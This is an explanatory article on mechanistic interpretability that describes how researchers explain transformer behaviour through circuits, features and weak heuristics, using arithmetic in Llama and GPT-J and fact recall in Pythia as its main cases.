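# Explaining neural networks that compute with many overlapping heuristics

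## Background: heuristics, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Developers choose the architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the computation themselves. Training produces it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Researchers sometimes find that a network has learned a method that could appear in a textbook. In other networks they find many weak, partly redundant rules of thumb. No single rule solves the task, but the contributions of all the rules add up to the right answer. It is harder to say what a good explanation of such a network would be, since the obvious candidate, a full list of the rules, may be too long to use.

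*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Few existing explanations come close to meeting this definition.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and predicts the next token. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000. The transformer first looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues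 (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of what it extracts from them to the stream. MLPs work on one position at a time. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. A neuron therefore has a condition, which is the inputs that make its activation large, and an effect, which its fixed vector determines.

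After the last layer, a matrix *U* (the unembedding) turns the stream at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Since the stream is a sum and the matrix is linear, the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

logits = (token vector) · *U* + Σ (output of each head) · *U* + Σ (output of each MLP) · *U*

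Researchers can calculate the direct contribution of every head and neuron to the logit of every possible next token. However, most transformers rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the sum of these contributions is exact only when that factor has been calculated for the given prompt. What a late neuron adds also depends on what earlier components wrote to the stream, so a head can have a large effect on the output while contributing almost nothing directly.

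The softmax function then converts logits *z* into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 0.2 higher than another's is only about 1.2 times as probable. Ten contributions of 0.2 in the same direction add up to a difference of 2, which makes the token more than seven times as probable.

### Heuristics and features

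A heuristic is a simple rule inside a network that responds to a pattern in the input and favours some outputs, but does not solve the task alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found one in a neuron of Llama3-8B. The neuron activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it favours the right answer, 158, along with about thirty wrong ones. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of such rules whose combined effect produces the answer.

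Neurons are convenient units of analysis because the architecture defines them, but they are often poor ones because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use the term "features" for patterns of internal activity that represent something, whether or not they line up with any one neuron. For example, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label a few sentences with arbitrary words such as *foo* and *bar* and leave the last sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, they isolated a direction in the residual stream that signals that some label in the prompt has already occurred twice.

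Single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which can work if each feature is rarely active. For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active, it produces negative values along the other two arrows, and setting negative values to zero removes this interference. The features still interfere when two are active together.

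To recover features from superposition, researchers train a sparse dictionary, a small auxiliary network with far more entries than the activations have dimensions. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, takes an activation vector *x*, computes a list of entry strengths *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the vector as *x̂* = *Df* + *c*. Training pushes *x̂* close to *x* while keeping nearly all of *f* at zero. Each column of *D* is a candidate feature, such as one that is active on text about cats. A transcoder has the same form, but it is trained to predict what an MLP will add to the stream from the vector that enters the MLP.

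With both tools, the number of parts in an explanation depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. A larger dictionary may replace the single cat feature with separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. The rebuilding is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries inserted, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing budget.

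### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that carries out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example, from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

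Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by interfering with the network. One method, ablation, removes a component to see what changes. Setting the component's output to zero is crude because later layers may depend on its typical value, so Wang and colleagues replace the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. These prompts have the same grammar but three unrelated names, so an ablated head still passes on the grammar and loses only the information about who did what.

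The choice of reference can decide the result. When Gao and Gao kept only their 67 named heads and replaced every other head's output with its average over ordinary text, the behaviour vanished, but it vanished just as thoroughly when they kept a random set of heads. The test could distinguish a good set from a bad one only when the averages came from closely matched prompts.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Suppose we run a model on "the capital of France is" but replace one attention head's output with its output on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that head carries information about the country. The method does not detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

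### One algorithm, or many partial rules

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network turns each input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for a few frequencies *w*, which places it at an angle on a circle. It then combines the two inputs using the trigonometric identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The logit of each candidate answer *c* is close to a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) over five frequencies, and all five waves peak together only at the correct *c*. This sum accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and ablating the rest slightly improved it.

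Nobody has found a comparable formula for what Llama3-8B does with "226 − 68 =". Three rules illustrate how it could reach the answer. One raises the score of every number from 150 to 180. A second, hypothetical rule raises every number that ends in 8, so 158, 168 and 178 now score highest. A third raises every number from 140 to 165, which leaves 158 with the highest score. None of these rules subtracts. Explaining the answer requires listing the rules and describing how their effects combine, and another arithmetic problem may use different rules.

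The two pictures can overlap, since many weak parts may add up to one algorithm if there is enough regularity among them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on the clock task and found that each neuron on its own gives a noisy, biased signal about the sum. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel in a kind of majority vote, and a single formula describes the total. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that, even for modular addition alone, different training settings lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

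### What to ask of an explanation

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and most later work uses some version of them. Here *M* is the whole model, *C* is the circuit, and *F*(*C*) is how much higher the right name's logit is than the wrong name's, on average, when everything outside *C* is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. GPT-2 small has an average lead of 3.56, and the 26-head circuit falls 0.46 short of that, so it keeps 87% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues use a scale on which a network with every component ablated scores 0 and the intact network scores 1. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B scores 0.96. Both measures use averages, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half can get a perfect score on the first.

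A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses. If a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, one alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same set *K* of components from the circuit and from the full model. They require |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| to be small for every *K* inside *C*. In the example, if *K* is the whole of the sub-circuit one has found, the circuit is left empty but the model still works because it has the other sub-circuit. There are too many subsets of 26 heads to check them all, so the researchers sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads revealed little, but a search that built up *K* step by step to maximize the gap found one of 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

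A circuit is minimal if every component in it is needed. For each component *v*, there must be some set *K* such that, once *K* is removed, removing *v* as well changes *F* noticeably. The test removes *K* first to account for redundancy. In the toy model, for example, removing any part of one sub-circuit has no effect unless the other has already been removed. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though some changed the result by only about 1%.

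In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that an explanation matches the network's outputs. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, also called mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer.

Two networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a network with feedback loops and a simple chain that produce identical outputs at the delay they tested. No number of such input–output trials can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The researchers also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from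 one another only in their random starting point. All six get the Mary-and-John task right at least 98.9% of the time, but GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needs two. A circuit built from the network's own heads is safer than an outside imitation, but a description such as "this head copies names" can still be wrong without changing the circuit's score.

An explanation should also predict the model's behavior on cases that nobody used to build it. The GPT-2 circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so a prompt that repeats both names ought to make the model more likely to choose the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, it did so 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts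 without knowing the circuit.

Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Gao and Gao used the direct contributions of heads in Qwen3-4B to predict that ablating the seven largest contributors in the last layers would reduce a lead of 0.68 by 0.3 to 0.5. The ablation reduced it by 0.16, with an error range that included zero. The strictest requirement is a guarantee, a bound that holds for every input in a stated set. Average scores cannot provide one, as the jump from 0.7% to 23% after adding one sentence shows.

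An explanation must also be one its reader can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat good explanations as compressions that aid understanding, which rules out a zip file, though it is shorter than the original. Explanations are hard to keep both complete and short when there is a long tail of components whose individual effects are small but whose total effect is not. In Gao and Gao's experiments on Qwen3-4B, no single head was necessary, and the most damaging ablation of one head reduced the right answer's lead of about 1.3 by only 0.14. A set of 79 heads kept roughly 60% of the lead, so they expanded the circuit to 189 heads. With invented words as labels, the smaller set had fallen 0.47 short of the full model's lead of 1.14, but the larger one exceeded it by 1.26, because the heads it left out were on balance pushing against the right answer. The larger circuit is therefore less faithful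 as measured by |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|. Gao and Gao described whole populations of heads rather than giving a minimal list. They characterized each population by the direction its heads respond to or add to the residual stream, and checked that this direction mattered more than a random one.

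## Sorting heuristics into types: how language models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a convenient ability for trying to list every heuristic a model uses. Problems such as "226 − 68 =" vary only in their two numbers and operator, so a researcher can run the model on a whole grid of them. Nikankin and colleagues did this for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B and three other models, to find out whether the models had learned a general method or memorized their training data. They concluded that the models do something in between, combining many small memorized rules.

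### From the whole network to 3,200 neurons

The researchers first had to find the components that matter. For each operation they collected 100 problems that the model answers correctly, and another 100 for evaluation. They patched single attention heads and MLPs, one token position at a time, with their outputs on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model moved from the right answer, 158, towards the other problem's answer, 38:

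effect = ½ · [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Here P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the same probability after it. If the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is ½ · (2 + 1) = 1.5.

Few attention heads had much effect. In Llama3-8B, three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies one token, either the first number, the operator or the second number, to the final position. The MLPs do most of the computation. The first MLP adds information about each number's properties at that number's position in the prompt. For instance, one of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8. The MLPs in the middle and late layers act on the final position, where the answer must appear. Besides the MLPs, addition, subtraction and division each need only six heads. Multiplication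 needs 20, and its circuit is the least faithful of the four, at 0.90 compared with an average of 0.96.

To see where the answer first appears, the researchers trained a linear classifier at every layer and token position to read it off the residual stream. The classifiers succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. This suggests that the MLPs in the second half of the network write the answer.

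They then patched the neurons in those MLPs one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations. This makes 3,200 neurons per operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons that matter for one operation are unique to it, so at this level of detail Llama3-8B has four partly overlapping arithmetic circuits.

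### Naming what a neuron does

Nikankin and colleagues drew a grid for each of these neurons, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, both from 0 to 300. They coloured each cell by how strongly the neuron activates on that problem. Many grids showed easily recognizable patterns. For example, a neuron whose activation depends on whether the first number is even produces stripes, while one that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band.

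The grid shows a neuron's condition. To find the neuron's effect, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream (the logit lens) to see which numbers that vector favours. Some neurons, such as the one for results between 150 and 180, depend on both operands and favour the matching results. The researchers call these direct heuristics. Others, called indirect heuristics, depend on only one operand, and later layers seem to use what they write instead of it favouring any particular answer.

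From the grids the researchers drew up five types by hand:

- A range heuristic responds when a value lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- A modulo heuristic responds when a value leaves a given remainder, such as 0 on division by 2.
- A pattern heuristic responds to digits in certain places. The pattern "1.2" means 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
- An identical-operands heuristic responds when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such neurons favour the answer 0.
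- A multi-result heuristic, which occurs only in division, favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

Range, modulo and pattern heuristics can each apply to either operand or to the result, so a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" matches many of them at once. For example, the first number is even, the result lies between 150 and 180, and the result ends in 8.

An automatic procedure then decides which neurons implement which rules. To test a neuron against the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180", for example, the procedure records the neuron's activation on every subtraction problem. Because this rule is a direct one, the procedure multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the problem's right answer, which measures how much the neuron helps on that problem. It counts the number *k* of problems that fit the rule, takes the *k* problems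 on which the neuron helps most, and computes the share of them that fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. A neuron can get several labels. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the rest.

A single threshold is easier to pass for broad rules than for narrow ones. About half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron with no preference would score about 0.5 on that rule and would need little more to pass. The same neuron would score about 0.07 on a rule about remainders modulo 15. A neuron can also score 0.6 when four in ten of the problems that activate it most strongly break the rule it supposedly implements.

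### Removing the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to check that the model relies on the neurons as their labels suggest. In one, they took a heuristic, set every neuron with that label to zero, and compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that do not. From an average of 95%, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the problems that fit, and for most heuristics it fell less on the others. The researchers give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. Some neurons fail to activate on problems that fit their rule, so a neuron for even first numbers may not activate on 226 − 68. Also, each problem falls under several types of rule, so the remaining neurons still push towards the right answer.

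In the other experiment, the researchers used a problem's operands and correct result to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

This is a real prediction, because the numbers in a problem were enough to identify the neurons it depends on. It is a little weaker than it looks, since the labels come from activations over the whole grid of problems, so the neurons removed already tend to activate on problems like the one being tested. The experiment also shows that these neurons affect the output, which strong activation alone does not guarantee.

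The list is less useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers considered two explanations for why Llama3-8B gets some problems wrong: too few heuristics might apply, or the ones that apply might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model solved with 50 it failed. The failed problems had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. Someone who used the list only to count applicable heuristics would therefore expect the model to do better on the problems it gets wrong. Predicting failures requires knowing how strongly each neuron contributes, which the list doesn't include.

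Nikankin and colleagues analysed published training snapshots of Pythia, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the last at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each snapshot, the neurons that would last until the end of training accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced.

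All these tests used bare symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, posed the same problems to three Llama models as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. The three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and agreed less as more neurons were included. When the researchers labelled the shared neurons with the same five types and the same threshold of 0.6, a neuron usually fell into the same family in every format. For problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, they also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The transfer shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but it is weaker evidence about the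 individual rules, because activations from a successful run already carry the right answer. The stable labels are better evidence that the types belong to the model's arithmetic in general, rather than being specific to the four-token prompts.

### The same ability as a sum of waves

A separate line of work describes addition using Fourier analysis instead of a list of rules. Fourier analysis rewrites any sequence of values as a sum of waves with different periods. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93" until it got 99.7% of them right. They then broke each layer's contribution to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520 into waves.

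The waves that stood out had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with some very long ones. A long wave has a broad crest, so it raises all the numbers near 108 without singling one out. Zhou and colleagues call this approximation. They call the job of the shorter waves classification. A wave of period 2 raises every even number, and a wave of period 10 can raise every number that ends in 8. Added together, the five largest waves in the final logits peak at 108.

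They tested the division of labour by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs. Here "long" means a period above about 10.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The type of error also changed. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. The number embeddings that a model learns from ordinary text already contain the short waves, and these seem to matter a great deal. GPT-2 small reached only 54% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch, but 100% when it started with fixed, pretrained embeddings.

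Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned the waves into a geometric account of three models that nobody had trained specially for arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a later version of Llama3-8B. They propose that the residual stream at the token for a number *a* is close to

*h*(*a*) = *C* · [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), … ], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

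where *C* is a fixed matrix and the list has nine entries, one for *a* itself and two for each period. With one period, the points climb along a line while they circle around it, which makes a helix. On the circle for period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same angle.

To test the fit, they ran a model on a sum with a wrong first number, then restored the residual stream for the correct number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Substituting the nine-entry helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a generic nine-dimensional compression and 3.09 for a polynomial in *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which is evidence against the formula being so flexible that it could fit any data.

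Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the method found in the small network trained to add modulo 113. The account holds up fairly well at the level of neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems. When they replaced the input to each of these neurons with a formula built from waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, performance was roughly 75% of what the real values give.

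They did not find the step that combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but could not isolate the multiplication these identities require. They also say that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together, since the helix for *a* + *b* had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

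### How far the two descriptions agree

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of one team's description translates into the other's. A neuron whose activation has period 10 in *a* + *b* is, in the taxonomy, a pattern heuristic for the last digit of the result. Period 2 corresponds to parity. A neuron with a long period is active over a stretch of neighbouring numbers around its peak, like a range heuristic. The layers also roughly match. Nikankin and colleagues place GPT-J's answer-writing neurons from layer 17 onwards, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the MLPs from layer 19 turn a finished sum into logits. Many direct heuristics may therefore be individual neurons' contributions to the last stage of the Clock.

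Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier account as a partial view, and their list of heuristics supports this. They tested remainders for many divisors and dropped 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched, which implies that some neurons did match 7, 11 or 13. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 do not produce rules of that kind. The list also covers four operations, while the helix works best on addition and subtraction. The helix formula did worse than the generic compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0.

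The two accounts also differ on order. In a bag of heuristics, each rule adds its contribution to the answer, in no particular order. In the Clock, some parts of the network compute the sum as an intermediate result, which other parts then use. If such a result exists, it should be possible to take it from the network's run on one prompt and insert it into the run on another.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August, and also gave it plain sums. For the month, the offset and the answer, they searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream whose contents they could swap between two prompts to swap only that quantity. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the input month almost perfectly. Just after it, success dropped by about 80 percentage points, and they could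 swap the answer instead. The pattern was the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition, which suggests that the model combines the two inputs at that layer in all these tasks.

The MLP there appears to produce an ordinary sum. When the researchers inserted the contents from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 wraps round to. Inserting the contents from the question about August into an addition prompt produced 14. It sometimes produced 114, an expected error for a representation made of waves with periods up to 100, in which 14 and 114 are represented identically. The model had often computed the correct sum even when it gave the wrong month. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, inserting the contents into an addition prompt produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

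Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP, which fall into separate clusters. Each cluster computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This finding comes closest to joining the two accounts, because a single neuron in the period-2 cluster looks like a parity heuristic, while the clusters together encode the sum in a form that later layers can use. To steer the model to a different sum by editing the waves, the researchers had to make the edit ten times the waves' natural size, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. That leaves a possible role for the thousands of late neurons that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued. For addition, at least, the evidence favours a compact shared step with a large collection of rules around and after it.

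Neat geometry in a network is poor evidence of how it computes. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle at the token where the month appears, but this doesn't show that it adds months by moving around that circle. Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle at the final position until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had computed the sum. Similarly, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fourier structure appears universally in how language models represent numbers, but a linearly separable layout arises only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. The case that models use waves to add therefore depends on the interventions.

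### Does a sorted list explain anything?

Researchers disagree about whether even a complete list of heuristics, with every label correct, would explain how the model does arithmetic.

In informal discussions of interpretability, some people hold that networks consist entirely of heuristics, with those in each layer feeding those in the next. On this view, a set of heuristics seems to be a sufficient explanation of one run on one prompt if people can understand it and it meets the criteria Wang and colleagues used for circuits, which are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Several different sets might qualify for the same run, and all of them would be acceptable. It would not matter whether the network's "real" feature is a red triangle or the combination of red and triangle, provided people can follow the account. In arithmetic, for example, the same neuron may be described as a rule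 about last digits or as a wave of period 10.

A large enough bag of heuristics can imitate any computation, so the claim that a network is a bag of heuristics doesn't rule anything out. Defenders of the view accept this and rely on the further claim, which could turn out to be false, that people will be able to understand the heuristics. Critics reply that understanding the parts does not guarantee understanding the whole. Anyone can learn what a computer's basic logic gates do in a minute, but they can learn almost nothing about the program it is running from a chart of millions of gates.

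Defenders of the hypothesis argue that nobody would have to hold millions of heuristics in mind. One run of a model may involve a manageable number, automated tools can help interpret them, and the result should at least be easier to read than the raw network. Critics think the hypothesis is too vague unless it limits how heuristics combine. They suggest, for example, that each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or pass on no more than 30 bits. Defenders would rather gather more evidence before committing to such numbers.

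The logic-gate objection has most force where heuristics feed other heuristics, because the result then depends on how they are connected. Direct heuristics mostly just add to the logits, so each can be interpreted separately and their contributions summed. Indirect heuristics pass information to later layers, and a label such as "responds when the first number is even" doesn't specify what those layers do with it. The number of neurons is also a problem. Stopping Pythia from solving a single arithmetic problem meant disabling 25 neurons in each of many layers, several hundred in total. Sorting them into five types makes that number manageable but leaves out the strengths of the heuristics, and whether the model answers correctly depends on those strengths.

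Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a philosophical account of why lists of a model's heuristics are so untidy. They argue that a language model is a "motley mix of mechanisms" because training puts little limit on how many it acquires. It ends up with several for each task, from memorized fragments through shallow shortcuts to compact general procedures. These run in parallel with little central control, and their combined effect determines the output. One of their examples is addition, where mechanisms for parity and the last digit work alongside others that estimate the size of the sum. On this view, a model can have both a bag of heuristics and a general algorithm, such as one based on waves, so finding one does not rule out the other.

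Beckmann and Queloz argue that this affects how much we should trust models. People value explanations that cover many facts with few principles, and rely on thinkers who look for them. But a model's success on a wide range of problems does not reveal whether it used a unifying procedure or many shortcuts. Even when researchers find a unifying procedure, other mechanisms may override it. They cite work on syllogisms in which a circuit tracks logical form correctly, yet the model still tends to reject valid arguments whose premises sound absurd. A researcher who found only that circuit would wrongly expect the model to accept those arguments. Sorting a model's heuristics into types helps here because it records the shortcuts as well.

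A simple description of a network may not need to match its parts. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, defend the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern can be real and explanatory without corresponding to any single mechanism. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have had the thought and nothing in their heads may consistently correspond to the belief. Ascribing it to them still helps to predict what they will say. Their paper is about grammar, but "the model computes the sum and then converts it to a month" could be real in the same sense, even if hundreds of mismatched neurons carry it out. Futrell and Mahowald expect that researchers will have to get used to "shades of gray" about which algorithm a network uses. This defence covers descriptions that predict something new, as the addition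 account did when it predicted February. A taxonomy of heuristics must be justified in the same way, and so far its best prediction is which neurons a given problem needs.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the types from patterns that people can recognize. They acknowledge that the model's own abstractions may differ, and they would prefer a method that finds the types without human bias. The choice of grid also affects the labels, since a neuron that responds to second numbers from 105 to 205 is labeled "100 to 200". Human choices also shaped the wave account, where Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period 100 partly because people count in base 10. Feucht and colleagues relied less on such choices. They trained detectors for every period from 1 to 150 and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of this work concerns models that read a number like 226 as one token. Gemma-2-9B,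 a Google model, reads it digit by digit and must have some further procedure for putting the digits together.

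## How many weak heuristics add up to one answer

Most direct heuristics in Llama3-8B favour many numbers at once, yet their sum can single out one answer. Suppose all logits start at zero and heuristic *k* adds *c*ₖ(*i*) to the logit of token *i*. The softmax divides the exponential of each logit by a total that all tokens share, so dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the total and leaves one factor per heuristic:

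P(*i*) / P(*j*) = Πₖ exp(*c*ₖ(*i*) − *c*ₖ(*j*))

Heuristics add to the logits, so their effects on the odds multiply. A heuristic that adds 3 to the logit of 158 and nothing to that of 159 multiplies the odds of 158 against 159 by e³, or about 20. Two such heuristics multiply them by about 400. A heuristic can also raise many numbers at once. If it raises two numbers equally, the odds between them stay the same, though it may lift both above all the others.

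### Three rules and a thousand answers

Suppose the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and three rules each add 3 to the logits of certain numbers. The first rule applies to numbers from 150 to 180, the second to numbers that end in 8, and the third to numbers from 155 to 165.

| Active rules | Logit of 158 | P(158) | Closest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.001 | All other numbers tie with it |
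| 150 to 180 | 3 | 0.013 | 30 numbers tie with it |
| 150 to 180, ends in 8 | 6 | 0.09 | 168 and 178 tie with it |
| All three | 9 | 0.50 | 12 numbers at 0.025 each |

The third rule can't identify the answer on its own, because it raises ten wrong numbers along with the right one. It is decisive here because 158 is the only number that all three rules raise.

The strength of the rules matters too, as Llama3-8B's arithmetic mistakes showed. The probability of 158 would be 0.15 if each rule added 2 logits instead of 3, and 0.79 if each added 4.

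### Recalling a fact

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a vote of this kind when a model completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and 106 handwritten prompts. Each prompt gives the model two clues, a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of). They calculated each attention head's direct contribution to the logits, then split it by the tokens the head attended to.

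"Summing Up the Facts" describes four mechanisms that language models use to recall facts. Subject heads read the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read the relation and raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as the names of countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position also mostly raise the scores of answers of the right kind. On "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Italy" gets the highest total because it is both a country and a fact about the Colosseum.

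Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that work against the right answer. The wrong answers also show signs that the model adds up separate contributions. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, it ranks France first, Belgium second and Paris third. Belgium is a country unrelated to the tower, and Paris is the city where the tower stands.

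Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each directly increase the logit for the right answer, if those components differ in which other answers they raise, and if their sum favours the right answer even when individual components do not. The second condition excludes a model that adds two copies of the same component to become more confident. Their toy example is a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to the logit for "false", so the total favours "true" only for multiples of 6.

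One way to test whether a mechanism matters is to cut its direct path to the logits and measure the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The test cuts only the direct path because later components tend to compensate when a head is removed entirely. For questions about countries, cutting the relation heads' path raised the loss to about eight times its usual value. For questions about which sport someone plays, cutting the subject heads' path raised it by only 17%. The overall shares therefore hide large differences between types of question.

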